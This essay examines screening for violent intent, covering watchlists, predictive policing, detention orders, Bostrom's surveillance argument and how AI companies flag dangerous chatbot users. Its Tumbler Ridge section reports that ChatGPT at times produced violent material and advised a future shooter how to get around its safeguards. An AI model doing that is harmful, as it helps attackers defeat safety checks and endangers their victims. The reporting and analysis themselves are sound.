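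A stricter rule can therefore leave more ill people at work. Suppose that 100 employees become seriously depressed in a year. If reporting it means three months of other duties on full pay, perhaps 60 will report it and 40 will stay in their dangerous posts. If it means permanent removal, perhaps only 10 will report it and 90 will stay. These numbers are invented, but they show why the nuclear programmes try to make temporary removal painless and encourage people to report themselves. Even so, a technician who hopes for promotion may worry that a suspension will hurt their chances.

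Colleagues stay silent for other reasons. Schouten cites a study of 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. In 97 per cent of them, managers or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand. Like the studies of attackers' leaks, it covered only people who had already done harm. Schouten also describes a survey at a large energy organisation, which found that people were less likely to act on worrying behaviour when the colleague was senior or when they doubted that a report would stay confidential. The main obstacle was that they were unsure whether they had understood what they saw.

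Employers may also ignore what they do know. Nidal Hasan's superiors knew about his poor work and extremist views, but the Army was short of psychiatrists, so it promoted him and sent him to Fort Hood in Texas. He killed 13 people there in 2009.

### The case for deterrence

Supporters of certification can argue that it works mainly by deterring would-be saboteurs from applying, since they may not want to face a background investigation, a psychologist and years of observation. Removal figures would not show this effect. Schouten reports a little evidence for it from a survey of terrorist threats to nuclear facilities by Hegghammer and Dæhli, who observed that the difficulty of recruiting insiders seems to have put terrorists off. But armed guards and the small number of suitable insiders may explain this as well as screening does.

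Entry checks cannot deter someone who does not yet have the intent. Schouten notes that insiders who turn against their employer after joining seem to be more common than those who join in order to do harm. Motives also change over time. Money was the only motive for 74 per cent of Americans who began spying in the 1980s, but for just 7 per cent of those who began between 1990 and 2007, 57 per cent of whom acted out of divided loyalties. Checking people's debts would therefore have been more useful against the earlier spies.

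The fear that deters a saboteur may also keep an ill employee from seeing a doctor. A programme that is strict about lies but lenient about illness deters saboteurs better and leads fewer employees to hide an illness, though an employee who has already hidden one then has a reason to keep hiding it.

### The two-person rule

Nuclear sites supplement judgments of character with the two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon or its critical parts. According to GAO, people responsible for items such as nuclear explosives at Energy Department sites must keep each other or the items in plain view. The Defense Department does not count people as having access to a weapon if certified colleagues who could recognise an unauthorised act are watching them.

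Screening is inefficient when saboteurs are rare, but a two-person rule is very effective. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 certified people would sabotage a weapon if they could. A screen that caught half of them would reduce the risk from a person working alone to 1 in 20,000. If people had to work in randomly assigned pairs, the chance that both were saboteurs would be 1 in 100 million. The rule also produces no false positives, because it treats everyone alike.

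This calculation assumes that the second person is always alert. If 1 partner in 20 is too bored or too trusting to notice anything, the risk from a pair rises to about 1 in 100,000, only ten times lower than the risk from one person working alone. *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* (Dumas, 2001) describes reports from the 1970s that guards at an American nerve gas depot raced their vehicles and held marathon card games to pass the time. Arsonists burned down an old railway station inside the depot while the night shift was playing poker.

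Boredom and drink are therefore security problems even if nobody on the staff wants to do harm. The best argument for the reliability programmes as they are is probably that they can remove people who would be too drunk, drugged or ill to stop a saboteur, though they may be poor at finding one. The Defense Department also forbids pairing two people who have only interim certification, so that at least one member of each pair has passed the full checks.

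The two-person rule works less well outside nuclear sites. After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two crew members always be in the cockpit, but it relaxed this advice in 2016 and German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. A cabin attendant might not recognise a dangerous autopilot setting or be able to overpower a pilot. In a pathogen laboratory, requiring a second scientist could have stopped Ivins from working alone at night, but that scientist might not notice a colleague pocketing a tiny sample, which could be grown into more.

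Other safeguards, such as sensors, locks and codes that no one person holds in full, also do not depend on judging anyone's character. Under the Energy Department's rules, before managers add a new kind of post to the Human Reliability Program, they must check whether physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary and, if practicable, introduce those controls instead.

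## Deciding what may be done to a person who is flagged

Unlike locks and two-person rules, which treat everyone at a site alike, a screen for intent singles people out, and someone then has to decide what to do about each of them. The possible responses range from rereading a file to years in prison, and evidence that easily justifies the first may be far too weak to justify the last.

### Matching the response to the evidence

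The cost rule introduced earlier works well for mild responses, but it is dangerous on its own for severe ones, because a big enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost anything. Criminal law guards against this by requiring a minimum standard of evidence for serious measures, however terrible the suspected crime. A sensible scheme would use the cost rule near the top of this table and standards like those of American criminal law near the bottom.

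| Response | How sure to be | Review the person should have |
|---|---|---|
| Second look | A result somewhat better than chance | A trained reviewer, who deletes the record if nothing turns up |
| Offer of help | A specific worry about the person | Freedom to refuse without penalty |
| Refusal of a service or post | A concern about this person that the screener can put in writing | Reasons, a chance to correct mistakes, and an appeal to someone else |
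| Watchlisting | Reasonable suspicion, based on conduct | Regular independent checks and an expiry date |
| Surveillance | Specific facts that would persuade a judge | A warrant with a time limit, and notice afterwards if that is safe |
| Arrest | Probable cause to believe the person has committed a crime | A prompt court hearing |
| Detention | Proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt | A trial and an appeal |

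American courts have not fixed percentages for these standards, but McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, asked federal judges for theirs, and the answers averaged roughly 30 per cent for reasonable suspicion, 45 per cent for probable cause and 90 per cent for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Three positive results in a row on the imaginary 99 per cent test for terrorists leave about a 3 per cent chance that the person is a terrorist, which is too low to justify a watchlist entry. On these figures, four would be enough for an arrest but not for a conviction. Courts also generally want facts about the particular person, and a test score may not count as one.

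Even the mildest responses to a flag can escalate unless someone prevents it. The digital rights group epicenter.works warns, in *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, that air passengers wrongly flagged from their booking records can end up under police investigation or barred from the country they were flying to. The group does not count such cases, but the risk is a good reason to separate the person who reviews a flag from the officer who can act on it.

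Refusing someone a job or a service is harder to judge, because the harm depends largely on what they lose. A customer can easily replace a music subscription but may not be able to replace a bank account.

### Watchlists and people listed by mistake

An American agency can nominate a citizen or permanent resident for the terrorist watchlist if it reasonably suspects them of involvement in terrorism, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025). People on the watchlist's No Fly List cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States. Others on the watchlist may face extra searches at airports and sometimes have an air marshal on their flight, and permanent residents may lose the chance of citizenship. Police officers who stop a listed driver for a traffic offence receive a warning to approach with caution. The watchlist also has a category for people who do not meet the standard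 of suspicion but are connected with someone who does.

The government normally refuses to confirm or deny that anyone is on the watchlist, because a terrorist who knew could change plans or destroy evidence. Innocent people therefore cannot find out either. Between December 2021 and September 2023, citizens and permanent residents sent about 20,000 complaints to the redress office for travellers. Only 289 of these, or 1.5 per cent, were related to the watchlist. The rest had other causes, such as random searches.

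Of those 289 complaints, 21 came from people whom officials had confused with someone on the list, and the other 268 came from people who were on it. After a review, the government removed 88 of the 268 and moved nine to a less restrictive category, so more than a third got some relief. Officials reject fewer than 2 per cent of nominations when they are first made. This suggests that a review in which the person takes part finds errors that internal checks miss. It doesn't mean that a third of the whole list is wrong, because people with a good case are probably more likely to complain, and some of the 88 may have belonged on the list until their circumstances changed.

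People on the No Fly List can ask for the reasons and submit evidence in reply. Nine did so in the same period. By the end of it, the government had moved one to a less restrictive list, and the other eight were still waiting. The only person who took an appeal to the head of the TSA lost.

People also stay on watchlists after the reasons for listing them no longer apply. The ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* describes a 2009 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, which found that one person had stayed on the list for almost five years after the FBI resolved the case. More than 50,000 records included no reason for the listing, so nobody could tell whether to remove them. GAO (2025) made 24 recommendations for preventing and correcting errors, and the seven agencies concerned accepted all of them.

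In November 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport two months later, and the State Department then revoked her visa. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. The government fought her lawsuit for eight years. It conceded at the trial that she was not a threat, and in January 2014 a judge ordered it to correct its records.

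In June 2014 another federal judge, in a case brought by 13 Americans who could not fly, held that the redress process was unconstitutional because it gave them no meaningful way to contest their listing. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* notes that the government now tells citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the No Fly List. It generally still does not tell travellers why they face extra screening. Taking a person off the list does not always end their lawsuit. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to remove him if he became an informant at his mosque. The government removed him in 2016, during his lawsuit, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the case could continue because the government had not shown that it would not list him again.

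### Police who scored individuals

In 2013 the Chicago police began using a computer-generated list of people thought likely to be involved in a shooting. Commanders were supposed to warn these people and direct them to social services, but received little guidance on how. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the 426 people on the first list with similar people not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The evaluators suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings.

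Over the following year, three of the city's 405 murder victims were among the 426 people on the list. People on the list were murdered at about 47 times the average rate in the city of 2.7 million, so it did identify people in danger, but it missed more than 99 per cent of the victims. The list could have been a reasonable way to decide whom to offer help, but it was a poor basis for suspecting anyone.

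A later version scored almost 400,000 people. The police abandoned it in November 2019, and two months later the city's inspector general criticised it for unreliable scores and for counting arrests that never led to a conviction.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents using their arrest histories and other records, and sent deputies to the homes of those it judged most likely to offend. According to a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, deputies targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years, and fined some families for things like overgrown grass. They visited one 15-year-old boy, who had stolen motorised bicycles, 21 times in under five months, although he already had a probation officer. Property crime fell about as much in Pasco as in neighbouring areas without such a programme. Residents sued, and in a December 2024 settlement the sheriff's office admitted violating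 their constitutional rights and paid $105,000.

Nobody in Pasco had separately decided that the evidence justified these visits. The visits followed once the computer had ranked someone highly, and the families had no hearing at which to object. Limiting what a score can trigger would have protected them better than making the score more accurate.

### Silence and unequal errors

People who never appear on a list may change their behaviour for fear of being put on one. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism before and after Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in June 2013. Views fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. Fading public interest in terrorism could explain part of this, though Penney did not find the same fall in other groups of articles. In a PEN America survey of 520 American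 writers, published in 2013, 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The respondents were members of a free-speech organisation, so other people may worry less.

This matters for prevention as well as for freedom, because threat assessment relies on relatives and friends to report what they hear. After 2001, a New York police unit mapped the cafes, shops and mosques where Muslims gathered and noted their conversations. A police chief testified in 2012 that the unit's work had produced no leads in six years. A family that knows about such a unit may hesitate to tell the police about a son who has started to frighten them.

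Screens can also spread their errors unevenly, even when nobody intends it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, the score had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. The developer replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were true, as a formula published by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explains:

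false positive rate = odds before the test × sensitivity × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value

If an imperfect test has the same sensitivity and predictive value in two groups, its false positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so the odds were 1.04 and 0.64. Equal sensitivity and predictive value would therefore make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high among black defendants as among white defendants. "Reoffending" here meant a new arrest, so heavier policing of black neighbourhoods may have produced part of the difference in base rates.

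Terrorism is so rare that a difference in rates between groups barely changes the risk that any one member poses. Yet a screen that uses group membership puts nearly all its false positives on that group, as in Sageman's example of a sweep that would arrest 250,000 harmless Muslims. Watchlists can have the same effect through name matching alone. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, an advocacy group, examined a leaked 2019 copy of the American watchlist and estimated that more than 98 per cent of its 1.5 million entries were Muslim names. Many entries are aliases or concern foreigners, and the figure does not measure how many were mistakes. But someone with a common Muslim name is more likely to match an entry by accident than someone without one.

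### Keeping terrorists in prison after their sentences

Australian courts can detain people for what they might do if they have a past terrorism conviction. *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code* (Naylor, 2024) sets out the legal test. The scheme covers adults in custody who have committed a terrorism offence that carries at least seven years in prison. A minister applies to a Supreme Court, which can make a continuing detention order if it is satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that the person poses an unacceptable risk of committing another such offence, and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. An extended supervision order, which lets the person live in the community under conditions, requires the court to find only that the unacceptable risk is more likely than not.

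The first test is less strict than it sounds, because the court has to be nearly certain that the risk is unacceptable but doesn't have to think that the person will probably offend. It could be 95 per cent sure that a prisoner has a 10 per cent chance of helping with an attack, decide that this chance is too high, and keep the prisoner detained. Nine out of ten people detained on that basis would not have helped with an attack.

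The government's experts estimated the risk with the VERA-2R, which did little better than chance in Corner and Taylor's study. If 3 per cent of released violent extremists would commit another such offence, the study's likelihood ratio of 1.7 means that only about 5 per cent of those rated high risk would do so.

The Department of Home Affairs had this study from May 2020 but did not disclose it, although the law requires the government to hand over evidence that weakens its case. In December 2020 a court ordered three more years in prison for Abdul Nacer Benbrika, who was nearing the end of a 15-year sentence for leading a terrorist organisation. The reliability of the risk assessment was a central issue at the hearing. The study came to light only because the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official reviewer of these laws, noticed it on Corner's web page and compelled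 the department to produce it.

When Justice Hollingworth of the Victorian Supreme Court reconsidered the case in 2023, the government's own expert rated Benbrika's risk "moderate-low". Hollingworth found that he still posed an unacceptable risk of radicalising other people, and in December she replaced his detention with supervision. She limited the supervision to one year instead of the three the government wanted, partly because of the hidden study. In her published judgment, she called the department's explanation "utterly disingenuous" and recorded that someone had asked the researchers to rewrite their findings to be more favourable to the department.

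Grant Donaldson, then the Monitor, had already recommended in March 2023 that parliament abolish continuing detention orders. His INSLM report opens with the White Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, whose messenger is in prison for a crime he has yet to commit. Donaldson doubted that anyone knows whether these laws have made Australians safer. He worried that the process could be abused and thought it significant that neither Britain nor New Zealand had a comparable scheme. The Law Council of Australia's *Law Council Calls for Reform to Abolish Continuing Detention Order Regime* (2023) supported his recommendation, and Liberty Victoria and the NSW Council for Civil Liberties called the orders arbitrary detention.

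Supporters of the orders can reply that a convicted terrorist is not a random member of the public, and that a judge hears evidence from both sides. The Strategist's *Protecting Australians from convicted terrorists* calls the recommendation a misjudgement and defends the orders as one part of a system that also includes education and rehabilitation. The High Court upheld the scheme in 2021, finding that its purpose was to protect the public rather than to punish. But the majority listed the duty to disclose among the safeguards, and the department was failing to meet that duty at the time.

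The government took more than three years to respond. In August 2026 it tabled its reply and introduced a bill that would extend these and other powers for three years, according to *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws* (2026), a joint release by two ministers. In an opposition speech, *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026; Second Reading*, Leeser (2026) explains that control orders would replace renewable supervision orders as the main way of managing serious offenders in the community. Control orders are restrictions that courts can also impose on people with no conviction. The bill would raise their maximum length for those aged 14 to 17 from three months to 12.

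Detention orders seem to have survived, since the bill extends post-sentence orders and refers to offenders under detention. Parliament had passed a counter-terrorism bill by 20 November, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of “Fascist-Ready” Counterterrorism Laws* (2026). It was very probably this one, because the old powers were due to lapse on 7 December. Leeser and the ministers cited the attack at Bondi in December 2025, in which 15 people died at a Hanukkah celebration. Post-sentence orders can't stop an attacker who has no earlier terrorism conviction.

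### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument for going much further. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many useful balls and some harmful ones, but so far no black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes", nuclear bombs that people could make at home. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and a large industry, but nobody could have ruled out easy nukes before physicists worked out the details.

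His argument for surveillance rests on several premises:

1. Technology may one day let a single person or a small group destroy civilisation.
2. Among billions of people, at least a few would do it.
3. Ordinary policing would not catch all of them in time.
4. Milder measures, such as restricting the technology, would not be enough.
5. Preventing this is worth the cost of watching nearly everyone.

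Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings and alert human monitors when someone seemed to be making a forbidden weapon. He thinks this could cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He does not propose building the system now, nor does he assert that there is a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

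Critics of the first premise point out that no such weapon exists, and that inventions can also help defenders, as vaccines do. Bostrom can answer that he only needs such a weapon to be possible, and that our survival so far is weak evidence about technologies not yet invented. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it doesn't justify surveillance today, which would require showing that a particular technology was close to giving individuals this power.

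The second premise is more plausible, although estimates of how many people want to kill everyone are little more than guesses. The number matters a great deal. If *n* people would each make one attempt, and surveillance independently misses each of them with probability *q*, the chance of stopping them all is (1 − q)ⁿ. A system that stops 99 per cent of attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of stopping all of eight attackers, so something well short of universal surveillance might be enough if there are only a handful. The same system would have almost no chance of stopping all of 1,000, and even one that stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts would let at least one through about one time in ten.

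Bostrom's system would avoid some of the trouble with predicting intent because it would look for people making a weapon, and very few harmless people assemble a bomb at home. But it would watch 8 billion people. If it wrongly flagged each person only once a century on average, it would still raise 80 million false alarms a year, or about 220,000 a day.

Much of the dispute over the third and fourth premises is about alternatives to watching everyone. If a weapon needs a scarce ingredient or machine, governments can control that instead. Bostrom accepts that restricting dangerous technology would help, but thinks the restrictions would be hard to maintain if the ingredients were common and the knowledge had spread. The answer depends on what the weapon requires, so nobody can settle the dispute for black balls in general.

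The fifth premise raises moral objections. Donaldson and the Law Council object to imprisoning people for a crime they may never commit, and many would say more broadly that nobody should suffer for a statistical likelihood. Bostrom's defenders can reply that watching everyone punishes no one and singles people out less than a watchlist does, and that quarantine already confines healthy people because they might be infected. The first reply fails once someone is flagged, because armed officers may then arrive at an innocent person's door. The comparison with quarantine is weaker because quarantine usually ends within weeks and a test can often end it sooner, while someone suspected of a future crime may have no way to disprove the suspicion.

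Opponents also argue that a government with such power would abuse it, and they have examples from much weaker systems. Section 702 is an American law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the FBI has admitted improperly searching this material for people involved in the 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested at the 2020 racial justice protests. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helped expose such violations, was down to one member by April 2026.

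Defenders reply that these abuses came to light, and that better technology could log every search and keep most recordings out of human sight. Such safeguards would help against a dishonest officer, but much less against a government that controls both the system and its auditors. Bostrom himself recognises that universal surveillance could help a dictatorship take hold and last, which he counts as a possible catastrophe in itself.

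His supporters can also reply that, even if the premises are unproven, it could be prudent to build the system now and leave it switched off, because there might be no time to build it once a black ball appeared. But a later government could switch it on for its own reasons, and that danger would begin as soon as the system was built, whether or not anyone ever invented the weapon.

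## How AI companies look for dangerous users

AI companies already run a limited version of the system Bostrom imagined. Their software scans what people write to a chatbot and alerts human reviewers to anything that looks dangerous. In a few cases, the companies tell the police. They have published much more about how this works than about how often it is right.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence on ChatGPT. The company first screens content automatically. It uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to look for signs of danger, and other tools to compare what users write or upload with lists of forbidden material.

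Trained staff then read the flagged conversation and the messages around it, and look for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal the ban.

Staff investigate a few cases that suggest serious real-world harm in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and may do so even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

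The early steps are mass screening, and the later ones are closer to threat assessment, but OpenAI's investigators mostly have only the text to judge from. They usually respond with a ban, which barely harms an innocent person if another chatbot would meet their needs. A ban also does little to stop someone who is planning an attack, and the company can no longer see what that person is writing.

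Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), its Safeguards Team monitors for policy violations and can warn, suspend or ban users, who can then appeal. Anthropic does not normally disclose information about its users except in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, its privacy policy since July 2026 lets it give conversations to the police without a court order if it has a "good faith belief" that this is warranted. At both companies, the decision to disclose therefore depends on how staff interpret a few general words.

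### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, a teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. She lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI's software flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", in the words of a later lawsuit, and the case went to human reviewers.

About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed a user's violent ChatGPT logs, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's rule for contacting the police at the time required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company decided the account did not meet this standard. It banned her but did not call the police.

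She then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educator before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account after the authorities released her name, and passed it to the police.

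The journalist Mark Follman later read large parts of both accounts for the magazine Mother Jones. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that Follman found discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but at other times it produced violent material and advised her on how to get around its safeguards. On the day of the attack, she asked it about the timing of past school shootings.

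Hindsight makes the June 2025 decision look worse than it was, but the effect is smaller than in the Southport case because some OpenAI staff were alarmed at the time.

The requirement that a threat be imminent was badly suited to planned attacks. The shooting came eight months after the flag, so anyone who judged in June that no attack was imminent may well have been right. Ali Harbi Ali bought his knife five years before he murdered Sir David Amess. Requiring imminence makes sense for deciding whether to send police immediately, but it excludes people who are months from acting, when there is most time to stop them.

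Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. Officers could have asked about guns in the house and her mental health, which OpenAI had no way to check. Or they might have spoken to her once, found no crime and closed the case.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's software ever flagged the second account. Follman has asked, but the company has not told him. If the software did flag it, the reviewers failed again, and better training would help. Otherwise the detection failed, and training reviewers would not fix that.

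### The lawsuits

In April 2026 victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence for failing to warn the police, and argue that GPT-4o, the model the shooter used, was a defective product. One complaint alleges that OpenAI built it to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" (quoted in Brumfiel, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed 30 more suits in September, and the government of British Columbia filed its own later that month.

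The September plaintiffs allege, more specifically, that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police, but that the global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them to protect the company's image. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who oversees the investigators. Kwon calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denies that political or public relations concerns played any part. Neither denial addresses whether the investigators had recommended calling the police.

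Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, but OpenAI is contesting the lawsuits. In September it argued that courts in British Columbia should hear them, because the case involves that province's police, schools, gun laws and mental health services (motion quoted in Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The company also tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

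Four days later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company also defended ChatGPT's behaviour, saying the chatbot had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence that the chatbot often behaved as intended. They also raise a question about the monitoring, because so many refusals to one person are a reason for someone to look at the account.

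### Does a company have a duty to warn?

American law does not usually require people to warn others about a crime that someone else may commit, but psychotherapists are an exception. California's Supreme Court held in the 1976 Tarasoff case that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone may have to take steps to protect that person. The state later limited the duty to serious threats against victims whom the therapist can reasonably identify. OpenAI argues that it has no such special duty.

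The plaintiffs can point to similarities between OpenAI and a therapist. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and OpenAI employs trained staff to judge whether those things are dangerous. Calling the police would also have taken the company very little effort. But a therapist has met the patient, usually many times, and can ask what a remark meant, while a reviewer at an AI company may know nothing about the user beyond the text.

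The therapist's duty would also be poorly suited to preventing mass killing, because someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not name any of them. A duty limited to identifiable victims would not cover many of the worst plans. A broader duty to report every credible threat would cover more of them, but it would give companies a strong incentive to report too much, because the family of a murdered child can sue over a missed warning, while an innocent user who gets an unnecessary visit from the police has a much weaker claim, especially if the company acted in good faith.

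Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws that require companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that only the people who profit from these safety systems are checking them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, is more sceptical. He told Brumfiel that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, and he worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. He also sees the lawsuits as an attempt to regulate speech.

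A law could address much of Marple's objection by making companies publish their error rates and let outside auditors examine a sample of their decisions, including cases they chose not to report. It wouldn't have to require companies to report more users.

Privacy law may be less of an obstacle to reporting users to the police than companies have assumed. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can disclose their users' messages, but Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal court documents, so her ruling does not settle what a company may tell the police.

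### What conversations add and what they hide

A chatbot conversation can contain much better evidence than a flight booking or a phone record. A user may tell the chatbot the target, weapon and date of a planned attack, which is a form of leakage. Some attackers who tell nobody else might confide in a chatbot. Reviewers can also see how a person's ideas develop over weeks, and OpenAI points out that a pattern across messages can be worrying even when no single message is.

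AI companies could also help to find out how many harmless people say the same things as attackers, which studies of attackers cannot show. A company with hundreds of millions of users could count how many of them write that they want to attack a school. It would still need to know how many went on to do so, which it could learn only from the police or the news.

The number of harmless people is likely to be large. If users express a desire to hurt others as often as the public did in Clemmow and colleagues' survey, a chatbot with a billion users would have 128 million who do. Many other users write about violence without wanting to hurt anyone. A novelist may plan a fictional massacre in detail, a student may ask how the Columbine attackers got their guns, and a bullied teenager may write a revenge fantasy that reads just like a real plan.

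Software can therefore correctly detect dangerous content in a conversation even when the user means no harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a check that Anthropic made after discovering that contractors had been using Claude without some of its safeguards. Anthropic had a model search their conversations for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

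Contractors who test AI models write far more alarming things than ordinary users do, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often the software would flag the public. But Anthropic could clear most of the transcripts because it knew who had written them and why. A reviewer looking at a stranger's account doesn't have that information.

A chatbot company also sees only part of a person's life, and careful users may avoid its notice altogether. Van Rootselaar allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Decoder. She told ChatGPT that she would use another company's model, and OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent.

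Monitoring can also make people less willing to talk. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot once he hears that the police could read what he writes. The company then loses that evidence, and the chatbot can no longer try to persuade him to see a doctor.

### A billion users

The following example uses invented numbers to combine these difficulties. Suppose a company has a billion users, of whom 100 intend to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Its software flags 90 per cent of those 100 and 0.01 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then clear 99 per cent of the false flags and keep 90 per cent of the true ones.

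| Stage | People with the intent | Other people | Others for each real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1 billion | 10 million |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | about 100,000 | 1,100 |
| Kept by the reviewers | 81 | about 1,000 | 12 |

This system would be extraordinarily accurate. A positive result from the software has a likelihood ratio of 9,000, and the reviewers' decision has one of 90. Even so, a person the company reports to the police would have only a 7.5 per cent chance of being a real case, up from 1 in 10 million before screening. That is enough for a careful conversation, but far below the roughly 30 per cent that American judges associate with reasonable suspicion. The system would also miss 19 of the 100 would-be attackers.

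The result depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. If they cleared only 90 per cent of the false flags, the company would report 10,000 harmless people along with the same 81 real cases. If they did no better than the assessors who used the VERA-2R in Corner and Taylor's study, the company would report 54 real cases and about 36,000 harmless people. Reviewers may well do better, because many false flags will obviously be short stories or school essays. It will be harder to clear a harmless person who has written something that looks like a plan.

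It also matters whether the 0.01 per cent applies to users or to messages. The example assumes that the software wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000 over the whole period. Suppose instead that it wrongly flags one message in 10,000 and each user sends 1,000 messages a year. If the errors are independent, it would flag more than 9 per cent of users, or about 95 million people. In practice the number would be lower, because the software would flag some harmless users, such as crime writers, repeatedly. A company that advertises a low false positive rate should therefore state what the rate applies to, such as users or messages.

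### How one missed case lowers the threshold

Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa. The ministers were disappointed with what they heard, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, and the justice minister threatened legislation. On 26 February, OpenAI replied in a letter from its vice-president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026).

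O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible and would now report the account it banned in June 2025. She promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the software's thresholds. OpenAI still describes its standard as an "imminent and credible" risk, but it must be using "imminent" more loosely than before if it would now report an account eight months before an attack.

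The shooting may not have caused all these changes. O'Leary said the criteria changed "several months ago", which could mean before the attack, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. If they changed before February, the company could have used them to re-examine accounts it had already banned.

A missed attacker puts much more pressure on a company than a false alarm does. The Van Rootselaar case was national news in Canada, and OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits for not reporting her. A harmless person who is reported may never find out why the police came. Managers who want to avoid another scandal will therefore prefer to report too many people rather than too few.

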